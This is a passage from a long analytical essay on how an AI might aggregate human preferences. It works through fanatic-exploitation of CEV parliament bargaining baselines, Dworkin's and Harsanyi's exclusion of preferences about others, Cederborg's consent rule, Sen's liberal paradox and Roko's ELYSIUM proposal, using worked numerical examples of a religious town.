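The first full account of the original idea came five years later, in Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). It describes Kira, who is choosing dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and want the pork pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams and want linguine with clams, 10 care about all animals and want lentil curry, and 20 forbid pork. If everyone voted for their favourite, the pie could win with 40 votes. But the other 60 delegates want to rule out the pie, and nobody strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry.

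They also argue that the parliament resists fanaticism, by which they mean one theory dominating a decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory. A theory's number of delegates depends only on how probable the theory is, so higher stakes don't give it more votes.

### The parliament in the town

The first case leaves out F, the town's one fanatic. If each of the other 99 delegates votes for their favourite option, they expect a random dictatorship, which is worth about −14 points to each member of A, −21 to each member of B and −45 to each person without a religion. Tolerance is worth 9 or 10 points to each of them. If the delegates of A tried to keep voting for law A while the others voted for tolerance, the delegates of B would go back to voting for law B. So the two sides have good reason to agree on tolerance, and the AI carries it out.

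This improves on majority rule, which imposed law A, but it depends on keeping the delegates ignorant. CEV is supposed to ask what people would want if they knew everything the AI knows, and the AI knows there is no lottery. If A's delegates knew this too, they would stop bargaining and vote for law A. The designers would have to give the delegates vast knowledge while hiding from them how their votes work.

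The parliament should also vote only once. Newberry and Ord show that a parliament that holds separate votes can fall into the same cycles as majority voting, so Cederborg assumes a single vote on which successor AI to build.

### How one fanatic can take everything

If the delegates can't agree, each votes for their own person's favourite option, and they expect a random dictator to decide. Newberry and Ord dislike the name "random dictator" because their delegates bargain first, but it accurately describes what the delegates expect if bargaining fails. That expectation is their baseline for negotiation, so it determines what each side will accept.

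In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg argues that this baseline is disastrous. He assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, and reasons as follows:

1. A few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and sincerely want the AI to hurt them as much as possible.
2. Their delegates think that even a few votes for this maximum punishment give it some chance of happening, so they will vote for it unless they get a better offer.
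3. The heretics' delegates believe the same thing, and even a small chance of maximum punishment is terrible for the people they represent.
4. The fanatics would give up a small chance of maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
5. Most of the heretics' delegates therefore agree to vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

We can check this with 99 ordinary people and 1 fanatic. Suppose that, for an ordinary person, the best possible future is worth 1, getting nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. If bargaining fails, 99 delegates vote for the best future and one votes for hell. Each ordinary person's expected value is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Since this is below 0, they would rather give the fanatic the whole future and get nothing.

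If hell is worth −1,000, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. They would now accept any outcome better than −9.01, even one that guaranteed a great deal of suffering.

Suppose the fanatics make up a share p of the population, and hell is h times as bad as the best future is good. The lottery is then worth (1 − p) − p × h to everyone else. If p × h exceeds 1 − p, the others would rather give up the whole future than risk the lottery.

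| Fanatics' share of the population | Number among 8 billion people | How many times as bad hell must be as the best future is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 999 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 999,999 |
| One person | 1 | about 8 billion |

Fanatics can gain even below this threshold. If they are 1% of the population and hell is 50 times as bad as the best future is good, the lottery is worth 49% as much to everyone else as the best future. The others would therefore give up about half of that future's value to avoid the lottery.

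Now suppose F is back in the town. If the other 99 delegates vote for tolerance and F's delegate votes for punishment, the lottery is worth −1.09 to each member of A and B, and −0.1 to each person without a religion. Add a fifth option, in which everyone has tolerance but the AI also hurts the 99 enough to lower each one's rating by 10 points. Members of A and B rate this option at −1, and people without a religion rate it at 0. Suppose F rates it at 0.2, which is better than a 1% chance of the 10 points F would get from full punishment. All 100 residents then prefer the new option to the lottery, so their delegates could agree on it, even though it is worse for each of the 99 than life without any AI, which they rated at 5.

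The lesser punishment could be far worse than this. Cederborg's post describes a case in which the AI creates, for every heretic, 10¹⁵ minds that the heretic cares about as much as possible, and tortures those minds for 10¹⁵ years. The heretics' delegates would accept even this if the AI could think of something far worse, and he thinks a clever enough AI always could.

The full punishment would never have happened, because F has one vote in 100 and the option with the most votes wins. If the other delegates had refused to bargain, the AI would have adopted tolerance by 99 votes to 1. Instead, they accept real suffering to avoid a danger that the designers told them about but that does not exist.

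### How much a fanatic could demand

The arithmetic gives the most that ordinary people would concede. How much the fanatic actually gets depends on what it takes to satisfy them.

Suppose the fanatic's satisfaction rises in exact proportion to other people's suffering, and hell is worth −1,000 to everyone else. The fanatic would reject any deal that left the others better off than −9.01, because the lottery would hurt the others more on average, and the others would reject any deal that left them worse off than that. The only possible deal therefore leaves them at −9.01, and better negotiators couldn't improve it. If either side slightly dislikes gambling, they will settle close to this point.

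A fanatic who is easier to satisfy might get much less. Suppose a milder punishment, worth −5 to everyone else, would satisfy the fanatic half as much as hell. The others could offer a 3% chance of this punishment and a 97% chance of the best future. To the fanatic, this is as good as a 1.5% chance of hell, which is better than the 1% they expect from the lottery. The others' expected value would be 0.97 − 0.15 = 0.82. They might have to concede more, but they would have room to bargain. Cederborg's argument is therefore strongest when the fanatics' hatred is close to insatiable.

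The fanatics also don't have to insist that the final deal hurt anyone. Cederborg imagines a man called Steve who would drop his demand for punishment in return for extra resources, such as more control over distant galaxies. The more horrible the punishment he sincerely wants, the more he gets for giving it up.

In another of Cederborg's examples, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics agree to spare this half if its delegates vote to punish the other half. Converting and voting this way is the only sure protection these heretics have, so their delegates vote for the punishment.

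The rule can also favour the worst members of a decent movement. Todd and Jeff both campaign for animals. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff mainly wants other people to have the right morality, and he wants them punished if they still choose to eat meat after learning everything about factory farming. Nobody could tell the two apart in a debate, but Jeff would have far more influence in the parliament. Arbital used vegans as an example of how a small group could do good, but a parliament that included people like Jeff might spend most of its time making concessions to them.

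### What Yudkowsky conceded

In his 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky does much the same calculation for fanatics who make up 1% of the population, and concludes that "they can steal the entire future". He says this depends on most people having lopsided preferences, so that an enemy can do them far more harm than a friend with the same resources can do them good.

He says this is more than enough reason not to use the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also thinks ordinary humans probably shouldn't have tried to implement it anyway.

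This concession is generous, but it covers only the baseline. Yudkowsky keeps CEV and the idea of a parliament, and he doesn't say what should replace the lottery. Elsewhere, the article still relies on a parliament to give weight to minorities who care strongly about something.

Cederborg concludes, much more broadly, that the underlying fault in every group AI is that individuals have no real say over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He proposes to give them one. The arithmetic alone doesn't prove this broader claim, because the arithmetic depends on the lottery. But removing the lottery without replacing it brings back majority rule.

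### Why moral theories are safer

Newberry and Ord were right that a theory can't gain votes by attaching higher stakes to an outcome. But F's power comes from how much other people fear what F wants, and limiting F's votes doesn't reduce that fear.

Moral theories seldom create this kind of fear, but people can, because they sometimes want their enemies to suffer. Utilitarians disagree with believers in absolute rights about what is good, but they don't count violating a right as a benefit in itself. The parties in Kira's head disagree about pigs and clams, but none of them wants the dinner the others would consider worst.

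A person also decides how much to believe each theory. If Kira came across a theory that everyone else deserves torture, she could give it almost no delegates. An AI that gives every human one delegate can't do the same to F without giving up the equality that made the parliament attractive.

The stakes are also smaller, because a foolish bargain among Kira's delegates would only give her a disappointing dinner. But a parliament of theories wouldn't be completely safe. Someone who gave a 1% probability to a religion that demanded endless punishment for heretics would have one delegate in 100 very similar to F's. If that person controlled a superintelligence, the same calculation would apply.

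### Readers' objections

One reader of Cederborg's post thought the argument relied on there being no limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person. If there is a limit, the lesser punishment might already be close to it, and the heretics would have little reason to accept that punishment to avoid the worse one. Cederborg agreed that people with such a limit wouldn't accept it. But he thinks most people's limits, if they have any, are much further away, because the lesser punishment in his example includes only horrors that a heretic can understand, while a superintelligence could invent others.

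If hell were at most 1,000 times as bad as the best future is good, fanatics who made up one in a million of the population would reduce the value of the lottery by only about a thousandth. But fanatics who made up 1% could still push its value below zero for everyone else.

Another reader expected that the problem wouldn't arise in practice, because true fanatics are rare and probably nobody would remain one after enough reflection. But as the table shows, rarity protects people only if hell isn't correspondingly worse, and nobody has measured how bad hell would be compared with the best possible future.

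This reader also questioned whether suffering must be so much stronger than happiness. Evolution may have given us a greater capacity for agony than for joy, but an AI could design minds that can feel both equally strongly. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, fanatics would need half of the votes to take everything. But the delegates represent people alive now, whose informed preferences might still give more weight to suffering than to happiness, even if the AI could create minds without that imbalance.

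A later reviewer of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* pointed out that the argument doesn't depend on astronomical torture. The reviewer suggested a case with five people, one of them a sadist, and some cake and spanking. Here p is 0.2, so a spanking only has to be more than four times as bad as a cake is good for the other four to prefer giving up all their cake to facing the lottery.

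One could also object that a well-designed CEV should never let anyone gain by trying to harm others. This is a sensible aim, and the designers could start by requiring each delegate to fall back on what their person really wants if bargaining fails. That would stop a selfish person's delegate from bluffing about voting for hell, because the selfish person doesn't want hell. It wouldn't stop F's delegate from making the same threat, because F does want hell and would carry out the threat even with nothing to gain from it.

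### Choosing another baseline

In ordinary negotiations, the baseline is roughly what would happen if the parties walked away. Delegates inside an AI can't walk away, so its designers have to choose a baseline. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) examines several baselines for bargaining between moral theories, and we can test the same ones for bargaining between delegates who represent people.

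The parties use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, adjusted for parties of different sizes. For each possible deal, they calculate each party's gain over the baseline, raise it to the power of that party's share of the population, and multiply the results. They choose the deal with the highest product.

Suppose the parties are dividing the future, and the fanatics would be content with resources. Let them receive a fraction s, leaving 1 − s for everyone else. If bargaining fails, everyone else gets −h, and the fanatics get 0, the same as if they had received no resources. The solution maximises:

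(1 − s + h)^(1 − p) × s^p

The fanatics' share of the future is s = p × (1 + h), up to a maximum of 1, where p is their share of the population and h is how much worse than nothing failure would be for everyone else. If failure would leave everyone else with nothing, h is 0 and fanatics who are 1% of the population get 1% of the future. If h is 50, they get 51%. They get everything once h reaches 99, which is also the threshold in Cederborg's case.

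Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar general condition for a theory with 1% of the weight to get its way. A breakdown in bargaining must be far worse than losing outright for the other side, but hardly any worse for the 1%. When people bargain, the baseline they fall back to if talks fail should therefore not put most of them in hell.

Using each party's worst outcome as the baseline fails, because the worst outcome for most people is the one the fanatics want most. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that with two parties and two options, this baseline leads to exactly the same result as the random-dictator lottery. Excluding options that nobody wants doesn't rule out hell, because the fanatics want it.

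**Threats that the parties choose.** In 1953, Nash extended his theory by letting each party first choose a threat, which it would have to carry out if bargaining failed. He recognised that something must bind people to their threats, because they usually wouldn't want to carry them out. Binding threats would reward both sincere fanatics and bluffers. Someone with no hatred at all could gain by threatening hell, as long as the AI enforced the threat, and F could do so even without the AI's enforcement.

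**No AI.** Without a superintelligence, F can't punish the other 99 residents, so F can't demand concessions for sparing them hell. No deal can leave anyone worse off than they would be without the AI. But this baseline has the same weaknesses as the rule that allowed only Pareto improvements. F could still get compensation for being hostile or block every deal, and people who have power over others today would keep it until they agreed to give it up.

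**Equal shares.** If bargaining fails, the AI could divide the world's resources equally and let people use their shares as they like. This can be as bad as a lottery, though it sounds much fairer. Suppose F uses 1% of the resources to create and torture minds, and each unit of resources produces 100 times as much suffering as it could have produced good. To people who care equally about these minds, the baseline is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, the same expected value as a lottery that gives F a 1% chance of controlling everything. People who didn't care about F's victims would have no reason to offer F anything to stop, even though the victims would still suffer.

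The AI could give everyone an equal share and add a rule that nobody may use their share to hurt anyone, including minds they create. F would then have nothing to threaten the others with, whether or not F is sincere. F might still demand payment for agreeing to deals that would make heretics happier, but if the others refused, they would keep their shares and be safe.

| If bargaining fails | Does bluffing pay? | Does sincere hostility pay? |
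|---|---|---|
| A lottery picks a dictator | No, if delegates must vote for what their people really want | Yes, and it can leave others worse off than with no AI |
| Each party gets its worst outcome | No, if the AI knows people's real preferences | Yes, as with the lottery |
| Each party carries out its chosen threat | Yes | Yes |
| There is no AI | No, if the AI knows people's real preferences | Sometimes, but others can't end up worse off than with no AI |
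| Everyone gets an equal share to use freely | No, if the AI knows how people would really use their shares | Yes, if others care about the people or minds it would harm |
| Everyone gets an equal share and nobody may harm anyone | No | Only by withholding agreement, and others keep at least their safe shares |

The last baseline gives fanatics the least to gain, but it requires the designers to define harm before the bargaining begins. A member of faith A may believe that a neighbour who teaches children a false religion is doing them worse harm than any beating, because the children could lose eternal life. If the AI accepts this view, A's delegates can demand that B's schools close because they violate the baseline. If the AI rejects it, the designers have already settled one of the town's main religious disputes.

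## Ignoring preferences about other people

F gained power in the parliament because the AI treated F's wish to hurt people as one more wish to satisfy. An older idea is to exclude such wishes before anyone votes, bargains or adds up what people want. It is hard to decide which wishes to exclude, because many decent wishes are also about other people.

### Leaving out malice

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but he would have excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, traces this exclusion to Harsanyi's view that our utilitarian duty to satisfy people's preferences comes from goodwill towards everyone. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else. On this view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, and their other preferences, such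 as a wish for food, still count.

Ignoring preferences about other people fixes one problem with adding up everyone's preferences, in which 99 spectators who would each gain 11 points from a heretic's punishment outweighed his loss of 1,000. If the AI ignores their malicious pleasure, it leaves him alone. Chang notes that giving such pleasures less weight wouldn't be enough. At 1% of the normal weight, each spectator would gain only 0.11 points, but about 9,100 spectators would still outweigh the heretic's loss.

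Harsanyi's exclusion doesn't prevent majority rule in the town, though. The members of A may wish their neighbours well, in which case their mild preference that everyone keep A's law isn't malicious, so it still counts and law A still wins the vote.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies Harsanyi's idea to machines. He writes Alice's utility as her own well-being plus C times Bob's well-being, where C is a number for how much she cares about him. If C is negative, Alice is happier when Bob suffers. Russell thinks designers could reasonably, if cautiously, make a machine treat a negative C as zero.

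He also shows why envy makes this harder. Suppose Alice dislikes Bob being better off than she is, with strength E. Her utility is then:

w_A + C × w_B − E × (w_B − w_A) = (1 + E) × w_A + (C − E) × w_B

If E is greater than C, Alice gains from Bob's losses, as a sadist would. Pride in being ahead of Bob has the same effect. A member of A may want A's temple to be taller than B's without hating anyone, so a machine that ignored every preference of this form would also ignore much ordinary ambition.

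### Counting some people twice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have left out many more preferences. In a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books, he discussed a black man named Sweatt, whom the University of Texas law school had turned away in the 1940s because of his race. The school might have argued that local firms had no use for black lawyers and that donations from former students would fall if it admitted him. If most Texans also preferred segregation, adding up preferences might have supported it. Dworkin wanted to explain why excluding Sweatt would still have been unfair to him.

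Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about your own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people get. One of his examples is a community that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. Suppose 45 people want the theatre for themselves and 40 want the pool. Another 15 would use neither but want the pool because they think the theatre is immoral. If all the preferences are equally strong, the pool wins by 55 to 45. Dworkin calls this double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their own preferences and from other people's. The theatregoers lose because their neighbours look down on their tastes. The result would be just as unfair if the 15 wanted the pool because they admired athletes.

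Leaving out external preferences fixes majority rule in the first town. Members of A can live by their own law under tolerance, so they become indifferent between tolerance and law A, and tolerance wins by 48 votes to 0. Leaving out these preferences helps much less in the second town, where two faiths can ally and divide the third faith's property, because wanting the property for yourself is a personal preference and is not left out.

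The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. The 15 opponents of the theatre get no say in what the community builds. Chang agrees that "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needs to prove, and reports that Dworkin later said he only meant the phrase to summarise his argument.

Dworkin's better argument is that we count everyone's wishes because everyone matters equally. A Nazi's wish that Jews should get less because they are Jews conflicts with this, so a utilitarian who counts it is helping a theory that must be false if utilitarianism is true. Chang doesn't think counting the wish is strictly a contradiction, since you can think a view is wrong and still give weight to the people who hold it. But a utilitarian who does so is acting partly on whichever political theories happen to be popular. Similarly, an AI that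 counted A's wish for everyone to obey A's God would be acting partly on whichever religious beliefs happen to be popular.

### Charity and self-denial

Dworkin's rule excludes kind preferences about other people as well as contemptuous ones. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Michael Winger wrote that any form of charity, or any argument for a welfare programme, must depend on these external preferences. Dworkin replied that a programme of social justice should be judged on its merits, however popular it is. An official can argue that equality is good without citing how many people agree.

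An AI that only satisfies preferences can't make that argument. Under Dworkin's rule, it would count a hungry man's wish to eat but not his neighbours' wish for him to eat. His own wish would often be enough to get him fed. But Arbital's version of CEV doesn't consult animals, so their only protection comes from people who care about them, and Dworkin's rule would remove that protection.

Chang gives the example of people who consume little so that others can have more. Dworkin would leave this preference out too, because it depends on a view about what others should have. Suppose a monk fasts so that the poor can eat. An AI that ignored his reason would treat him only as underfed, and might force him to eat if that took few enough resources. Chang presumes that Dworkin didn't intend anything like this. He would count people's moral beliefs when they shape how people want to live themselves,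 and ignore them only when people want to impose them on others.

Dworkin admits that the two kinds of preference are sometimes impossible to separate. A white student who prefers white classmates has a preference about his own company, but it may come from contempt for black people. Likewise, a member of A who wants to live among fellow believers may love worshipping with them, despise faith B, or both. A superintelligence could see the mixture of motives more clearly than any official, but it would still need a rule for how to count a wish that was 60% fellowship and 40% contempt.

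### Cederborg's rule

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes a rule that gives people a say in which preferences about them the AI counts. The AI counts a preference about Steve, for example, only if it is concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule applies to preferences about everyone else.

In the town, F's wish for punishment is about the other 99 residents, but it isn't out of concern for them and none of them would approve of it, so the AI ignores it. F then has no preference among the four options, so F's delegate has no reason to vote for punishment. The other delegates no longer need to fear F's vote and can agree on tolerance without offering F anything.

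The table compares how the three proposals treat some typical preferences.

| Preference | Harsanyi's original proposal | Dworkin's | Cederborg's |
|---|---|---|---|
| F wants the neighbours to suffer | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| A member of A wants everyone to keep A's law, out of love for the tradition | Counted | Ignored | Ignored, unless the others approve |
| A resident wants a hungry stranger to eat | Counted | Ignored | Counted |
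| A friend wants Steve to keep his vow to fast, and Steve is glad of it | Counted | Ignored | Counted |

Cederborg's rule seems the best of the three on these cases. (Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's, according to Chang.) Cederborg offers the rule as the starting point for many possible designs, and considers this kind of protection necessary but not sufficient for safety.

The rule, as he states it, protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults. Suppose F wants the AI to create new minds and torture them. This wish is about nobody in the town, so the AI counts it, and residents who care about suffering might again make concessions to F to prevent it. The designers could extend the protection to every mind that can suffer, but they would have to decide which minds those are. The rule also does little about greed. If F wants Steve's land and doesn't care what happens to Steve, F's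 wish is arguably about the land, so the AI might still count it.

### Whether the wider claim depends on its definitions

Cederborg argues more broadly in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that no AI can both do what a group wants and give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. His proof is the case of Dave, the man who likes to crack his knuckles. The AI can't do what the group wants without changing Dave, which it wouldn't do if he had a say.

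Cederborg sets up the case so that no other factor could matter. Everyone, including Dave, even agrees that they all feel equally strongly about Dave cracking his knuckles and that the group's will is to stop it.

The conclusion follows if we accept Cederborg's idea of what a group wants. But an AI would leave Dave alone if it acted only on unanimous wishes or counted only personal preferences, and both are rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Cederborg rejects the unanimity rule because he thinks it would forbid every action in a large population. To exclude the other rule, he has to say that an AI following it no longer does what the group wants. Yet he also insists that a group has no wish until somebody picks a rule, and it is hard to see why that rule couldn't begin by ignoring some preferences. His best reply is probably that Dave's case doesn't need a rule,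 because everyone already agrees about what the group wants.

The incompatibility therefore seems to result more from how Cederborg uses the term "group AI" than from any fact about machines. A supporter of CEV could add Cederborg's rule and still call the result CEV, and the only remaining disagreement would be about the name.

More importantly, he claims that a safe AI must give people this influence, because he doubts that constraints outside its goal would protect them. Even a completely unselfish Steve would be at risk, because an AI that wanted to hurt him could hurt whatever he cared about.

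Cederborg supports this with an analogy. Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave none of his cells alive. An AI that does what Gregg wants will kill all his cells, and nobody would conclude that it had misunderstood him. Cederborg argues that doing what a group wants may likewise be terrible for its members. The analogy is useful but exaggerated, because Gregg's cells have no wishes, whereas any sensible rule builds the group's wish out of its members' wishes, and nearly all members want to avoid being hurt. The danger to Steve depends on how many people want to hurt him and how much power the rule gives them. The examples of majority rule and the parliament show that the danger can be extreme, but not that it is extreme under every rule.

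### When both people prefer what liberty forbids

Protecting people from other people's preferences has a drawback even when nobody is hostile. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the very modest idea of liberty that some things should be up to you, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of the community cares which you do. To respect liberty in this sense, a method of combining preferences only has to give at least two people the final say over one such choice each. Sen proves that no method can do this, work whatever people prefer, and rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, while always finding an option that no other option beats.

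The prude and the libertine show why. Their scandalous novel is *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and they rank the three outcomes as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it |
| Libertine | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude may decide whether he reads the book himself, and he would rather not, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The libertine has the same right and wants to read it, so the libertine reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the libertine, so the prude reading it ranks above the libertine reading it. As Econlib explains, society's preferences then form a cycle.

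If the AI ignores each man's wishes about what the other reads, their combined preferences no longer form a circle, but the AI gives the book to the libertine even though both men would rather the prude had it.

The same thing can happen with religion. Suppose two brothers, Amos and Joel, could use the one spare seat at a service of faith B. Amos is a devout member of faith A and thinks that attending would be a sin, but he would rather go himself than let Joel go, because Joel's faith is wavering. Joel is curious about the service, but would most like Amos to go and become less rigid. If each brother decides for himself, Joel goes, although both would prefer that Amos went.

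The brothers rank their options exactly as the two readers do, but Cederborg's rule may treat the two cases differently. Amos wants Joel to stay away because he fears for Joel's soul, and the AI counts this wish because it is a form of concern. If the prude merely finds the libertine disgusting, the AI ignores his wish. The AI therefore has to know why people want things as well as how they rank their options.

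Chang's solution to Sen's paradox is to let people give up their rights. The libertine could agree not to read the book if the prude reads it. Cederborg's rule could allow this deal, since each man could approve of the AI counting the other's wish. But once the libertine had given up the book, the prude would prefer not to read it either, so somebody would have to hold him to his promise. The AI could do that easily, but that doesn't settle whether it should force Amos into the service after he objects on grounds of conscience. People in need might also give up their rights for too little, for example by agreeing to live under law A in return for medicine.

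According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the paradox can still arise when each person describes the choices in their own terms, which some had hoped would soften it. For example, the prude might see reading the novel as corruption, while the libertine sees it as education.

Sen's theorem is a good reason to let people make deals, but it only weakly supports counting all their wishes about one another. Liberty does little harm in these examples, since the two readers and the two brothers each get their second or third choice, whereas counting every preference about others can lead to law A or worse.

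### The missionary

Ruth, a member of A, believes that Steve, a member of B, will go to hell unless he converts, so she wants the AI to convert him. Her wish comes from sincere concern for his well-being, so the AI would count it under the first half of Cederborg's rule, even though Steve objects.

If all the members of A felt as Ruth does, law A could win again. Under majority rule, an extra point each would be enough. If the AI adds up utilities, each member of A would have to prefer law A to tolerance by about 56 points, but someone who thinks that 49 neighbours face eternal torture could easily care that much. F might believe that pain purifies heretics' souls, in which case F's wish to punish them would also be a form of concern, and the threat would return.

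Cederborg thinks that essentially any common-sense reading of his rule would remove the threat. That is probably right about a fanatic who simply wants people to suffer. For Ruth, and for an F who means well, the result depends on whose idea of well-being the AI uses:

- **The believer's idea.** The AI counts both Ruth's wish and F's.
- **Steve's own idea.** The AI ignores both, but it is now doing little more than asking whether Steve approves, which the second half of the rule already does.
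- **The AI's idea.** It has to decide whether there is a hell. If it knows that there isn't, a better-informed Ruth would drop her wish anyway. If it can't find out, it has to decide how much a small chance of eternal torture should count.

The designers could avoid this choice by deleting the first half of the rule and counting a preference about Steve only if he would approve. This would do less harm than it seems, because the AI would still count Steve's wishes about his own life. He wouldn't starve even if it ignored his neighbours' compassion. The people most at risk would be those who can't speak for themselves or who ask for too little, such as infants, people with severe dementia, and people so depressed that they refuse help. The AI could try to work out what they would approve of if they were able to judge, but a baby has no opinion about baptism to start from.

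Requiring approval works well for missionaries who only want to be heard. Steve may well agree to listen to Ruth's case, and he can also tell her to stop.

### Blasphemy

Suppose Steve draws a cartoon that mocks A's prophet, and Ruth says it has hurt her as much as an insult to her mother would. The AI could interpret what she wants in three ways, and all three could be true at once. If she wants Steve to stop drawing, her wish is about him, and the AI ignores it unless he approves. If she wants to be spared the pain, it is about herself, and the AI counts it. If she wants people to honour the prophet, it is mainly about the prophet, whom the AI doesn't consult, so Cederborg's rule may not apply.

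Chang suggests a compromise for a similar problem, the public display of pornography. The law can consider people's wish not to encounter it themselves, but not their wish to stop others from seeing it in private. By analogy, Steve couldn't put his cartoon on a billboard next to Ruth's temple, but he could keep it in a sketchbook. Chang cites the philosopher John Rawls, who held that abhorrence of others' religious practices has no weight when we decide what is just.

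This is a reasonable way for neighbours to live together, but Ruth may think it doesn't address her objection. If she minds the insult to the prophet itself, it makes little difference whether she sees it, and an AI that only keeps it out of her sight would ignore the harm she cares about.

Counting her distress at merely knowing about the cartoon would be far more dangerous. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they found it very disagreeable even to know that a minority was present, and pointed out that a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority. In the town, the 9 residents without a religion would lose 540 points in total if the AI made them live by A's law. If each member of A lost 11 points from knowing that the nine lived without it, the members of A would lose 561 in total, and the AI would impose the law.

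### Compassion and justice

A wish can also be about two people. Suppose Ruth wants the AI to free a slave because she is concerned for him, but the slaveholder doesn't approve. If the wish has to pass Cederborg's test for both the slave and the slaveholder, the slaveholder can block it. If a wish only has to pass for one person, F can get around the rule by asking the AI to torture Steve and give his house to a homeless family.

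The AI could split these wishes into parts. It would count Ruth's wish for the slave to go free and ignore any wish she had for the slaveholder to suffer. It would count F's wish to house the family, if F really had that wish, and ignore the rest. But freeing the slave still takes something from the slaveholder, so the designers would have to decide that he isn't entitled to it.

Splitting doesn't help with people who believe in retribution, because the purpose of retribution is to make the guilty suffer. If a murdered man's family want his killer to suffer, Cederborg's rule ignores their wish unless the killer approves. The AI could still lock the killer up, because the other residents want to be safe. Opponents of retribution would welcome this result, but many believers in retribution would say that the AI had no sense of justice. Dworkin could reply that punishment can be just without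 popular support. But an AI guided only by people's preferences would need its designers to tell it what justice requires.

### Who would draw the lines

Somebody has to decide when a preference is "about" a person, what counts as concern and what counts as approval. If the AI put these questions to a vote, the members of A could define concern to include law A. If each person decided which wishes were about them, Ruth could say the cartoon was about her, and Steve could say her prayers for him were about him. So the designers would have to settle most of these questions before they switched the AI on, and they would be taking sides in long-running religious disputes, quite possibly without noticing.

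A superintelligence would then follow their definitions literally. Because Cederborg's rule is part of the AI's goal, the AI would have no remaining desire to hurt Steve and no reason to look for a way around the rule on F's behalf. But the rule only determines which wishes count, not which methods the AI may use. If the members of A want peaceful streets to worship in, which is a wish about their own lives, the most efficient way to provide them might be to persuade everyone else to leave. The designers would also need to protect people from harmful methods.

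The AI might also change what people approve of. Once it counted Ruth's wish to save Steve, it would have a reason to convert him, and he would then approve of many wishes about him that he now rejects. Counting only what he approved of before the AI existed would prevent this, but the AI would then have to ignore even an honest conversion.

People could also adapt to the rule. A sect that wants heretics to suffer would lose its influence, while one that sincerely believes suffering saves heretics might keep it. Over time, believers would have good reason to teach their children that suffering saves heretics.

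The designers should probably ignore a preference about someone else when they can't tell whether it comes from concern for that person. The person can usually still rely on their own wishes if the designers wrongly ignore a kind preference, but may have no protection if they wrongly count a cruel one.

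## Separate domains and agreed rules

Under all the rules so far, an AI makes one decision for everybody. People who can't agree on that decision could instead live apart, each under their own arrangements. Or they could accept a few common rules and leave their other disagreements unsettled. Either way, nobody would have to turn the whole population's wishes into a single goal.

### A utopia for each person

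*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024), by a writer known online as Roko, takes separation about as far as it can go. Each person would get their own utopia, based on what they would want if they knew more, and an AI called an Advocate to represent their interests. People could still pool their resources and live together. A few rules would apply to everyone. Nobody could torture people against their will or use a utopia as a weapon, and an Advocate could create a new mind only if that mind would enthusiastically consent to being created.

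Roko thinks most human conflicts come from living close together. Very isolated people need little policing, and hardly anyone starts a vendetta against someone on another continent. Once everyone has a place of their own, they mostly have to negotiate how to divide resources, which should be much easier than negotiating whose law is right.

In the town, the members of A would pool their shares and live under law A, the members of B would do the same under law B, and the 9 residents without a religion would live under neither. If the members of A only mind how the people around them live, their domain is worth the 10 points they gave law A. If they also mind what happens in B's domain, their own domain is worth 9, the same as tolerance. F gets 0, because everyone F wants to punish lives somewhere else.

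### A hill that two faiths claim

Separation works less well for things that people can't divide. Suppose both faiths believe that God spoke on a hill outside the town, and controlling it is worth 20 points to each member of a faith. Taking turns might be worth 12 points to everyone in both faiths. But if each faith thinks the other's worship defiles the hill, taking turns may be worth nothing to either. Tossing a coin for permanent control would give each person an average of 10 points, but one faith would lose the hill for good.

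One reader of Roko's proposal expected everyone to choose a virtual utopia, since the laws of physics would limit a real one. The AI could then give each faith a perfect copy of the hill. But many believers would object to the copy, as they would to an imitation heaven, because they believe God spoke on the original hill.

Roko suggests a kind of simulated war for disputes over what happens in someone else's utopia. Anyone could stop a computation by giving up as many resources as it uses, and the system would destroy both sets of resources. Since both sides would lose resources, they would have good reason to negotiate.

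In the discussion under the proposal, Cederborg replies that people who need very little could use this to kill people they dislike. In his example, ten people who need little of what they have spend the rest on shutting down the utopias of nine others. The members of A could do the same. If every resident had one share, and the 51 members of A could live comfortably on two shares between them, they would have 49 left over, exactly enough to shut down everybody else. Great wealth makes this easier because it leaves people with more to spare.

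Roko answers that the system would have to forbid threats, as most countries forbid protection rackets. But a ban on threats doesn't stop people who would be glad to carry them out, since they can do the harm without threatening it first. The designers could exempt people's lives from the mechanism, but A could still outlast B in a fight over the hill, because A has 51 shares to lose and B has 39.

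### Wishes about the whole world

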